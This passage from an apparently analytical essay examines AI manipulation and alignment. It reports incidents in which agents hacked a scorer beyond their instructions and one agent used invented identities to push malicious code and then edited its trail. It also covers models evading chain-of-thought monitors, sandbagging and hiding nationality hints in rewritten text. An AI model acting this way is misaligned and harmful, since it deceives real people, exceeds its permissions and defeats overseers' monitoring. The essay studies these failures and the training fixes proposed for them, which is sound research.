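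Most of this looks like an attempt to complete the task by any means. Confusion contributed, since the agents misjudged the scorer and often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. But many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, so confusion about what they were allowed to do doesn't explain it. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

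The agents' generosity towards each other fits this explanation less well. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success but give the others useful information. An agent that aimed only for its own score would have no reason to do this. Nobody had asked the agents to help each other, so this tendency is somewhat closer to the kind of unchosen aim that Karnofsky predicted. However, they mostly helped each other pass the same set of tests, so they may simply have treated the task as shared.

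The attack is weaker evidence about manipulating people, because the agents were mainly trying to deceive a machine. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to avoid detection by humans. One agent suggested to the others emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information), and the first agent accepted the veto. The agents still carried on hacking. Very few considered telling a human what was happening, and the investigators found none that tried.

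The incident shows that capable agents can pursue a passing score far beyond their instructions. It is unclear which rewards, if any, taught them to do so, because the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. It also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The other incident, at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, did involve deceiving people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

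In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

This was manipulation on most of the accounts discussed earlier, since the agent hid who it was, tried to create false beliefs and applied social pressure. The maintainer stood between the agent and the result it was seeking, much like the seller in Karnofsky's television example, and was not its judge. The agent seems to have manipulated the maintainer because it expected this to be useful, which supports the part of Karnofsky's claim about manipulating people as needed.

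The incident gives much less support to the part about arbitrary goals. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to solve the exercise AISI had set, and that deception emerged as a by-product. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", a name that suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never intended. Knowing that the agent's goal came from its instructions would not help the maintainer, but developers who want to prevent such behaviour need to know whether a system has its own goal or recognises too few limits in pursuing theirs.

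Confusion is harder to rule out here than in the attack on Hugging Face. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended limits to solve the exercise. AISI also hadn't told it to avoid social engineering. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain this behaviour. AISI was unsure when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world, and how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it thought the maintainer was a character in a game, its behaviour is weaker evidence that it would deceive someone it knew to be real.

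Repeating the exercise in a closed environment, changing one thing at a time, could help distinguish these explanations. If the agent stopped deceiving people when it had clear evidence that they were real, the most likely cause would be confusion. If it stopped when it had an easy honest solution, that would suggest it was trying to complete the task by any available means. Continued deception after the agent had solved the exercise would be the most worrying result, because the task would no longer explain it.

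AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It also observed only a few events, most of them part of one agent's sustained effort. So 9 runs out of 43 is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would deceive people in ordinary use.

### Recognising a test

The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that current models can reason about how they are being tested. They had read a paper about the exercises and used it to infer what a scorer would look for. Their conclusion was wrong, but they shaped their behaviour to fit it. A model that can do this while looking for a way to cheat could presumably also do it while deciding whether to behave well.

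A clean record can be much weaker evidence if the system recognises some of the tests. Suppose a system takes 5% of its opportunities to mislead people, but only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects nothing in 300 tests, the experimenters are almost certain to catch it. If it recognises 90% of them, only 30 tests can reveal the deception, and there is about a 21% chance that the experimenters will see none. They could not tell from the behaviour alone that the other 270 tests were useless.

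Recognising a test can also make a system behave worse. An agent that thinks it is in a simulated hacking contest may lie to people because it assumes they don't exist, just as an honest person may bluff at poker. An artificial test can therefore overstate the danger when a system behaves badly and understate it when the system behaves well.

Experimenters can estimate how much the appearance of a test affects a system's behaviour by running the same scenario in versions that look more or less like a test. If deception becomes rarer as the signs of testing become more obvious, the obvious tests underestimate how often the system deceives. If deception becomes more common, the system may be treating the scenario as a game. Finding no difference would be reassuring only if the most realistic version convinced the system that it was not a test.

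### Reading a system's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This can help observers choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Without the agents' written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues could have established that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, but they would have found it much harder to tell why. The obvious guess would have been that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

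Written reasoning is useful in this way only if a model writes down what matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

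OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Such tests show what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's more detailed system card, which reports a decrease on the company's standard tests and describes conditions with and without an incentive to evade. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial". It also notes that a 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

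OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. If the flags depended partly on written reasoning, Astra might have misbehaved less often, or it might have been caught less often. For example, suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and a monitor caught 80 of them, while Astra received 40 flags. Astra might have misbehaved in 50 tasks and been caught at the same rate, or misbehaved in 100 and been caught at half the rate. Independent checks of what the models did in each task would help show which explanation is right.

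OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and took this as a sign that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about elaborate schemes, which a model would probably have to work out in writing, but less so about flattery and misleading omissions. A shopping assistant doesn't need a long chain of thought to leave out a television's failure rate, so a monitor reading its reasoning might find nothing suspicious even if the assistant misled every customer.

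Future models may reveal less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that can do more of its processing inside the network before it writes anything. Their main concern was that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all. They were less concerned that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

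OpenAI agrees that researchers need ways to check a model's alignment besides reading its chain of thought. Experiments that change a judge's beliefs, or move a bonus from one television to another, rely on the model's actions rather than its explanations. They would still work on a model whose reasoning nobody could read, as long as it did not detect that it was being tested.

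## Why training might produce a system that refrains

A language model can already imitate both honest and dishonest people before developers reward it for anything. People who expect training to produce a system that refrains from manipulation rely heavily on this. They think a model may learn honesty from human writing or from its early training, and that later rewards may be too weak to remove it.

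### Restraint learned from human writing

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting what people will write requires some idea of what they believe and want. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users talk to. On this view, training a model on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer.

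This would explain a strange experimental result. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. When they kept the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the model did not become broadly malicious. Someone who slips in insecure code unasked is more likely to be malicious than someone who is just following instructions to write it.

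Marks and colleagues also cite research that found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that could increase or reduce this kind of misbehaviour. The researchers called it a "toxic persona", and it also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. But Marks and colleagues warn that such research may make their theory look better than it is, because researchers may recognise patterns that come from human writing more easily than patterns that come from later training.

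If the theory is right, a mostly decent Assistant might behave decently in situations that training never covered, because a decent person would. The theory also suggests that, before other evidence is considered, a model that draws on human characters is more likely to end up wanting to help than to collect prime numbers. Carlsmith makes a related point against the comparison with evolution. Natural selection couldn't make early humans aim at passing on their genes, because they had no such concept, but a language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are early in training, so these concepts are available to shape its motives. He accepts that a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

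Human writing also contains many flatterers, swindlers and spies. If a judge rewards the Assistant for flattery, the persona theory predicts that the Assistant will become more like a flatterer, and it may then mislead people in ways that nobody rewarded. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model with confidential instructions. Developers could train it to say that it doesn't know the instructions or that it can't reveal them. Both answers keep the instructions secret, but the first is a lie, and training on it may make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

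Fiction can even supply an arbitrary goal. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning to mention hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a cliché from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal. Because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, this isn't evidence that Claude normally has one. But it shows that imitating human writing can suggest bad motives as well as good ones.

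Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. The network might only simulate the Assistant, or it might have aims of its own and use the character to hide them. They mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. A ruthless human manager might do the same, so the result is compatible with the persona theory, but it also shows that a human-like character can be dishonest.

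### Whether early honesty lasts

Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, and rewards do little to strengthen behaviour that the model hardly ever tries. In the earlier example of the weak essay, the probability of flattery, p, rose on average by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). If honest habits had reduced p from 0.2 to 0.001 before the rewards began, the average gain per step would be about 160 times smaller.

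In her *Appendices*, Cotra discusses a comparison with children, whom adults teach not to steal while they are easy to catch. Most still don't steal when they are old enough to get away with it. Similarly, a model might learn to avoid deceptive tricks while it is too weak to conceal them, and keep the habit after it becomes more capable.

Cotra doubts this because early training could instil many other tendencies that happen to go with good results, such as curiosity, and because even a real aversion to tricks would have to survive large, consistent rewards for abandoning it. She also thinks a pretrained model is not much like an impressionable child, since it may have read many papers about reinforcement learning and could adopt a policy of maximising reward almost immediately.

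The same model has also read a great deal about honest people, which weakens her point about reading. Her point about consistent rewards has better support. The small chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings had almost always behaved well beforehand, yet harmful answers became common within a few rounds of training. A larger model's good behaviour might be harder to change, but good behaviour clearly does not always last when a model is trained on bad rewards.

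Honesty might also last because it is easier than lying. A liar has to keep track of both the truth and the lie, which most people find tiring. Cotra accepts that this might be enough to make honesty last if it earned almost as much reward as playing the training game. But she expects it to earn significantly less, because judges have large blind spots. She also points out that undercover agents manage to lie for years when their lives depend on it. She adds that people may find lying difficult because of how they evolved and that a network need not share this difficulty, though training that rewards honesty might create a similar one.

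Some machine-learning researchers are optimistic because gradient descent has often worked better than theory predicted. For example, making a very large network even larger can improve how well it generalises, although one might expect it to memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones. Cotra replies that such results show training is good at finding models that earn high rewards, including in new situations. A model that skilfully tells unfamiliar judges what they want to hear would be another success of this kind.

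Cotra also describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red, and then reward it for using that ability, for example by approaching red objects. They would predict that the model will do something else, such as approach purple objects, and be right. If they could do this often and in many areas, she would take more seriously the claim that a capable model won't play the training game even when doing so would earn more reward. This is a reasonable demand where deception earns more reward than honesty, but where honesty earns just as much, an optimist doesn't need to predict that training will miss a better strategy.

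### Scruples and written rules

An AI system might share the scruples that stop most ambitious people from lying or stealing whenever doing so would help them. Cotra objects that copies of the model she describes would have more reason to rebel than most people do.

The persona theory gives her some unexpected support. Marks and colleagues warn that a humanlike Assistant may see itself as mistreated, perhaps because people make it do menial work without its consent. It might then resent its developers and sabotage their work. Training it to deny that it deserves moral consideration could make this worse, since the model might infer that the Assistant believes otherwise and is lying. Human grievances may therefore carry over to the Assistant along with human scruples. But many people with grievances complain openly or refuse to work without deceiving anyone.

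Developers can also write down the character they want. Few stories have a hero who is comfortable with being switched off or modified, so a model is unlikely to learn such a character from ordinary text. Marks and colleagues see Claude's constitution partly as an attempt to create one. They cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and others, in which the finished assistant behaved better when a larger share of its pretraining text described AI systems behaving well, and worse when a larger share described them behaving badly.

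This approach avoids one problem with rewards, because a model can learn from a description without a judge scoring its answers. But developers normally then reward the model for following the rules, and the judges' mistakes could undo some of what the descriptions taught.

### The exchange between Karnofsky and Soares

In late 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Karnofsky that his draft essays on AI risk had left out a key difficulty. Soares thought that if training produced a system that could do important research, the system would probably be dangerous, even if the training looked fairly harmless. Karnofsky (2023) summarised their long discussion in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Soares reviewed.

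They agreed that an AI system would be dangerous if it was powerful enough to overcome humanity, pursued convergent instrumental subgoals, and did not reliably avoid "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions", such as releasing a bioweapon. Convergent instrumental subgoals are things that help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and staying switched on.

Soares and Karnofsky also agreed that these subgoals are strongly encouraged by training that mostly rewards results and pushes systems to do ever more creative things that people can't do. Such training probably also teaches a system to avoid only what looks dangerous to its overseers, and only when they can penalise it. A powerful system trained this way would stop holding back once nobody could catch and stop it. The two disagreed about whether a gentler method could avoid the problem.

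To find out where they differed, Karnofsky proposed a simple method that he thought was unusually safe. Developers build a language model about 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 and assume that pretraining alone makes it able to do the work of today's best alignment researchers. They then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to train it to act exactly as one particular researcher, Alice, would. With so few rewards, they have little opportunity to reward the wrong thing. Both men thought a completely faithful imitation of Alice would be safe.

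Karnofsky said that if this method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, humanity might get lucky with more realistic methods. If the chance was 10% or less, he would think people needed a major advance, such as much better ways of understanding what happens inside a network.

Soares expected the method to fail. One of his two premises is that a system can't do important research without picking up convergent instrumental subgoals. When Alice's plan runs out, she asks what she was trying to achieve, looks for obstacles, and learns things that may be useful later. A model without these habits would only appear to do research, for example by reanalysing the same part of a network. But the habits might also lead a model to ask what it really wants and arrive at goals that neither Alice nor its developers would accept.

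His other premise is that a system will learn to avoid plainly bad actions much more slowly than it learns these subgoals, at least if the avoidance has to hold in very unfamiliar situations. Human writing contains a lot about people overcoming obstacles, but much less about how a decent person behaves after discovering a reliable way to conquer the world.

Alice's ordinary behaviour doesn't show what her motives are, either. Even if she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because this would be a bad plan. A model could therefore predict almost everything she does while being wrong about why she does it. If the model has learned to seek power badly, its failure to gain power gives it feedback it can use to improve, but nothing similar will correct a slightly wrong version of Alice's decency.

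Soares's argument is important because it doesn't depend on judges rewarding lies. If it is right, better judges would not be enough to make a system safe. But it is more speculative than the argument from judges' mistakes, since nobody has built the system it describes.

Soares was about 85% confident in his view. He said his confidence came from playing an imaginary game against himself, in which one player describes how the system could go wrong and the other names training data that would have prevented it. He usually found that the system could still go wrong. Karnofsky thought someone who examined the question in much more detail than he had might reasonably become about 70% confident, but he didn't trust Soares to have thought it through as well as Soares believed.

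Karnofsky also had more specific doubts. He was asking only that a system avoid egregious acts, and he thought a realistic amount of training might teach it to do so. He also thought a system could do excellent alignment research while being rather stupid in other ways and without ever seriously reconsidering its goals. Several machine-learning researchers he had talked to seemed to understand and reject Soares's intuition, though he was not at all confident that they had understood it.

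A commenter on the exchange gave a concrete version of Soares's worry. When an approach fails, researchers ask what benefit they wanted from it and look for another way to get it. If developers ask a system to find a way to make AI accept correction, and it finds that this is impossible as they defined it, the same habit could lead it to look for loopholes. The commenter thought Soares overestimated how central this habit is to research, but still considered Karnofsky's proposed method "pretty doomed".

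Karnofsky also thought Soares should change his mind if AI systems trained with methods fairly similar to those of early 2023 did really useful alignment research and humanity was still here. At least some of these systems would also have to seem silly in important ways or show little sign of reflecting on their goals. To count as really useful, an AI would have to be the top contributor to a paper about as impressive as the weaker ones on a list of notable alignment work that included *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Soares was less hopeful of a clear signal, because he thinks a lot of supposed alignment research is hopeless.

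The AI research of 2026 doesn't clearly meet this test. GPT-5.6 Sol did useful work related to alignment when it helped analyse the attack on Hugging Face, but people led that investigation. OpenAI was testing the same model when the attack took place, so Soares could say that the ability to do useful work had come with a dangerous persistence in removing obstacles, while Karnofsky could say that the agents came nowhere near a catastrophe. Training has also relied more on reinforcement learning since 2023, so even a clear success might not be the one that Karnofsky described.

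### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward. In their view, the world such a system would most want to create would be worthless to people, and a superintelligent system could take over and create it.

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AI systems will have strange drives, but he doesn't think these would necessarily lead to catastrophe, because such a system could still reliably reject actions such as seizing power.

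Rejecting an action in this sense is different from trying to make it rarer. Someone who refuses to lie won't tell one lie now, even to avoid telling five later. A system that only aimed to minimise its total number of lies would tell that one lie, and if it were powerful enough, it might do something much worse to prevent the other five.

Carlsmith imagines a system guided by "schmonesty", a concept that leads to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some other cases. Whether the system is safe depends on which cases these are and what it does in them. He compares it to software that recognises cats in photographs. Specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool the software, but it may still be reliable enough on the new photographs people actually give it.

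This is a good argument against the claim that any imperfection in a system's motives leads to disaster, but it gives less reason to expect a system that refrains from manipulation. Suppose a shopping assistant's version of honesty forbids false statements but allows misleading omissions. The assistant might never try to seize power, and so be safe in Carlsmith's sense, but it would mislead customers every day.

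A prohibition also needs the right strength. If it is too weak, a system pursuing an ambitious goal will override it. If it is too strong, the system may become too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith also accepts that strange motives make it harder to predict a system's behavior in new situations, or to rule out that it is only pretending to be safe. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives is extremely dangerous, although he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

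He also thinks people who worry about AI often treat evidence unevenly. Many took the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, as a sign that alignment is hard. He argues that they should then count the scarcity of similar episodes since as a sign that it is easier than they feared. He adds that when models have deceived people or resisted control, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as completing a task, rather than for an alien long-term goal. He wrote this before the incidents of July 2026, but the agents in those incidents also seem mainly to have been trying to complete their tasks.

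### The dispute over alignment by default

Some people expect AI systems to turn out reasonably safe without any special breakthrough, which is often called alignment by default. Carlsmith is somewhat sympathetic to this view for the next generation or so of systems. He thinks that if they follow instructions about as reliably as current models do, people could get an enormous amount of useful work from them, including help with aligning later systems. But he says it is premature to be casually comfortable about this.

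Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, disagrees about what comes later. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will by default lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it. He points out that a system can't found a successful company or invent a new science by choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

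Byrnes distinguishes systems that imitate people from systems that have desires about the future and search for actions that will fulfil them. He doesn't expect an imitator to be ruthless, because most of the people it imitates are not. Systems built on reinforcement learning and planning are of the second kind. These methods find whatever actions score best, so he expects them to produce ruthless behaviour unless programmers find a way to prevent it. For example, the objective "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

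Byrnes thinks current language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he accepts that Claude's generally nice behaviour is some evidence in favour of current models. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), he wrote that language models still don't choose their actions mainly by reinforcement learning and search. But he doesn't believe imitation can lead to superintelligence. He thinks developers will either modify language models to rely much more on search and reward, or replace them with a different kind of system that relies on both.

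Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented writing, science and industry. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes thinks their mistakes would accumulate. If they kept whatever worked, results would gradually shape them more and human writing less.

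One commenter replied that people invented all these things without becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts as well as goals. If a model can imitate people well enough, perhaps it can also imitate how they pursue goals, including their scruples. Byrnes thinks models can imitate someone who has spent a month learning a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the process of learning well enough to apply it to a completely new subject. The commenter objected that this fault in today's models doesn't show that imitation can never work, but also thought that developers might build such a system and would probably make it ruthless by accident, unless they were very skilled or very lucky.

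This dispute depends partly on how much of a model's ability comes from imitation and how much from reward. Byrnes cites papers suggesting that reinforcement learning has contributed less than people assume, while the commenter observed that its share of training keeps growing. If Byrnes's account is right, the fairly good behaviour of today's models is poor evidence about systems that learn mostly from reward.

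Even if Byrnes is right that imitation keeps today's models from becoming ruthless, it may not stop them from learning smaller deceptions that users reward. The chatbots that learned to lie about failed bookings had learned most of what they knew by predicting human writing.

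## Changes to training that alter which system is favoured

The users in the booking experiment rated the chatbot before they could find out that it had booked nothing. If they had waited until they tried to travel, the same lie would probably have earned a terrible rating. Researchers have proposed several changes of this kind to training. Most are meant to stop a premise from holding, either in the argument from judges' mistakes or in the argument about aims. One instead addresses the sales assistant, which earns reward by misleading customers rather than judges.

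### Judges who make fewer predictable mistakes

The first premise of the argument from judges' mistakes is that judges err in predictable ways. People often err because they rate advice before they know how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that such a rating depends on the rater's forecast, which the system giving the advice can influence. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a chatbot advises a user, who then makes a decision. Another model simulates what happens next, and an evaluator rates the chatbot only after seeing the simulated outcome.

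In the main experiment, a chatbot helped simulated customers choose between three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customers had to ask about them. The researchers scored each customer's true utility. The score was −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked something they needed and 0 if they bought nothing. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid £1,500 when the cheapest suitable television cost £1,200 would score 0.8.

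When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the utility to 0.18. They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements.

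| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first rating would have slightly preferred the model that served people worse. The second rating comes closer to measuring informed wishes because people knew more when they gave it, but they had learned only one new fact. They had also chosen from set questions with prepared answers, so the study doesn't show how the chatbots would do in open conversation.

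Training only on shopping tasks also had some effect on other tasks. In tests for invented information, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. These changes are modest, but they suggest that training can strengthen broader tendencies, good or bad, beyond how a model sells products.

A chatbot could still exploit simulated hindsight. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation, because the simulator need not see what the chatbot said. Even when they used the small model they were training as its own simulator, average utility was 0.12. However, a chatbot can benefit from a simulator's mistakes without causing them. If simulated televisions never break down, the chatbot is not penalised for hiding a high failure rate. People in the study who bought nothing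 also learned nothing more, so they would not have found out if a chatbot had wrongly told them that no product was suitable.

Hindsight also has to stop somewhere. If evaluators see N steps of consequences, later events can change the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. Suppose each step is a month, γ is 0.9 and rewards range from −1 to 1. The total weighted rewards from two pieces of advice can then differ by at most 20. With 12 months of hindsight, up to 5.1 of that difference remains unseen, and with 36 months, up to 0.4. Real feedback would take that long to collect, which is one reason to simulate it.

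AI systems can also help judges notice mistakes. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a system argue for different answers and the judge rewards the more convincing copy. If one copy recommends a television without mentioning its failure rate, the other can win by pointing this out. The omission then reduces the first copy's reward, which also weakens the fifth premise, that nothing in the reward offsets the gain from exploiting an error.

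Debate requires more computation and more of the judge's time, and the judge still decides who wins. The copy defending the truth might lose on questions like the ten that fooled both the judge and the panel in the earlier example, and training would then reward both copies for defending the myth. Debate therefore seems more promising for facts that a judge can check once someone mentions them than for deeply held beliefs.

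### Schemes that take several steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting an AI system to strategies that human experts understand. Methods that help judges aim to expand the range of strategies they understand, but training may still find strategies outside that range. The proposal targets the fourth premise of the argument from judges' mistakes, that training strengthens a general rule for exploiting those mistakes, but only where the exploitation takes several steps.

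Rewarding steps instead of outcomes might seem to be enough, since reviewers can then mark down a misleading sales message. But ordinary reinforcement learning still gives each step credit for the rewards that come after it. If r_i is the reward at step i, training strengthens that step according to

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

A misleading message that gets past its reviewer can therefore gain from the good scores it makes possible later. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, uses only

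$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the action's results. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

In one test environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model assessed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a monitor deducted points if the new text mentioned it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The model could therefore do much better by hiding the nationality in the rewritten text in a way the monitor didn't detect.

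With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to vary the tone of its rewritten text according to the applicant's nationality, and it used that tone to make its decision. The monitor almost never objected. In one case, the rewritten text favourably described the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the text instead emphasised how little money was left over.

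With MONA, the reward for a correct decision no longer reinforced the rewriting step, so hiding a hint in the text brought no extra reward. The model's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality, and they stayed the same when the researchers changed the nationality. Both versions of the model received the same rewards at each step, so this is good evidence that scoring each step is not enough if later rewards still reinforce earlier steps.

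The monitor's penalty probably did not teach the model to be secretive. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The main drawback of MONA is that a system can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, one of its best moves looked like a blunder to top players. Training with MONA would probably not have produced that move. In a simpler test, an agent could block a camera to be rewarded twice for the same task. Counting rewards from further in the future during training helped when the overseer's estimates were poor, but it also made this cheating more likely.

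Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they thought the possible harm was still limited and better monitoring should come first. The attack on Hugging Face makes that advice less convincing for today's most capable agents.

MONA does not prevent manipulation that takes only one step, such as a flattering answer or an argument that persuades the overseer to accept a bad plan, because these earn approval immediately. MONA does weaken the first premise of the argument about aims, that training for ambitious tasks produces systems with aims, because the reward no longer favours long-term plans that the overseer doesn't understand. But a system might still have picked up an aim from human writing.

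MONA and simulated hindsight conflict. Liang and colleagues want evaluators to see results because a system can manipulate forecasts, while Farquhar, Varma and colleagues want to keep results out of the approval because rewarding them also rewards any scheme that produced them. When Farquhar's team scored each rewritten loan application by the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, the hidden hints returned. They recommend forecasts for future superhuman systems, along with other methods to prevent flattery. That seems sensible for agents whose plans nobody can follow, but hindsight seems more useful for a shopping chatbot, since customers can easily check how its advice turned out.

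### Influence on people's beliefs and wishes

Better judges don't remove a sales assistant's reason to mislead customers if the extra sales are real. One remedy is to give a system no credit for effects that pass through a person's beliefs or preferences. Rewarding a feed for the clicks predicted from users whose opinions it has not yet changed is one example. In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues gave a general version, in which the system chooses an action a to maximise

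$$U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})$$

Here Z is the part of the world that the system should not use as a means, such as a user's political views, and ā is a default action. The formula gives the utility of taking action a if Z developed as it would have under ā. The system then has no incentive to control Z, though it may still change Z as a side effect. Experiments alone can't determine this utility, except for effects within a single step, so developers would have to rely on a causal model that might be wrong.

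A broad exclusion also removes credit for honest influence. If an AI maths tutor got no reward for changing what pupils believe about algebra, training would not encourage it to teach them algebra. So developers need a rule that distinguishes good influence from bad. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible rules in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and found problems with all of them.

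| Whose preferences the rule uses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Changing people to make them easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The same, with even less protection for what they wanted before |
| The person's at the start | Preventing people from changing their minds |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Giving up on helping people improve their preferences |
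| The person's at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Often permitting only inaction |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Favouring clickbait |
| One chosen set, such as informed wishes | Choosing the wrong set |
| Every set the person could come to have, all of which must favour acting | Often permitting only inaction |

In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 points by his present preferences, but it turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, converting him produces a net gain from the third round. If it uses his final preferences, converting him produces a net gain immediately. Using his initial preferences would protect him, but if he started as a believer, the system would try to keep him a believer even after he had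 changed his mind.

Initial preferences can also lead someone into a life they dislike. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that used only his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he was.

The most cautious of the eight rules permits a policy π only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

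EU is expected utility, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Each θ is a mental state the person could come to have, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In Bob's case, only π_noop passes, because the Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories and the Bob who believes them disagree about every post.

The same numbers could also describe something good. Suppose a pupil hates music lessons at first but comes to love them, with the same 100-point loss and gains. A rule that uses only the numbers must either permit both the lessons and Bob's conversion or forbid both. Telling the two apart requires a further judgement about which influences are legitimate.

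Carroll and colleagues don't prove that every rule must fail, and they are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make acceptable compromises, as people do when they help one another. But their examples assume that the system knows what people want and how their preferences will change, both of which real systems would have to estimate.

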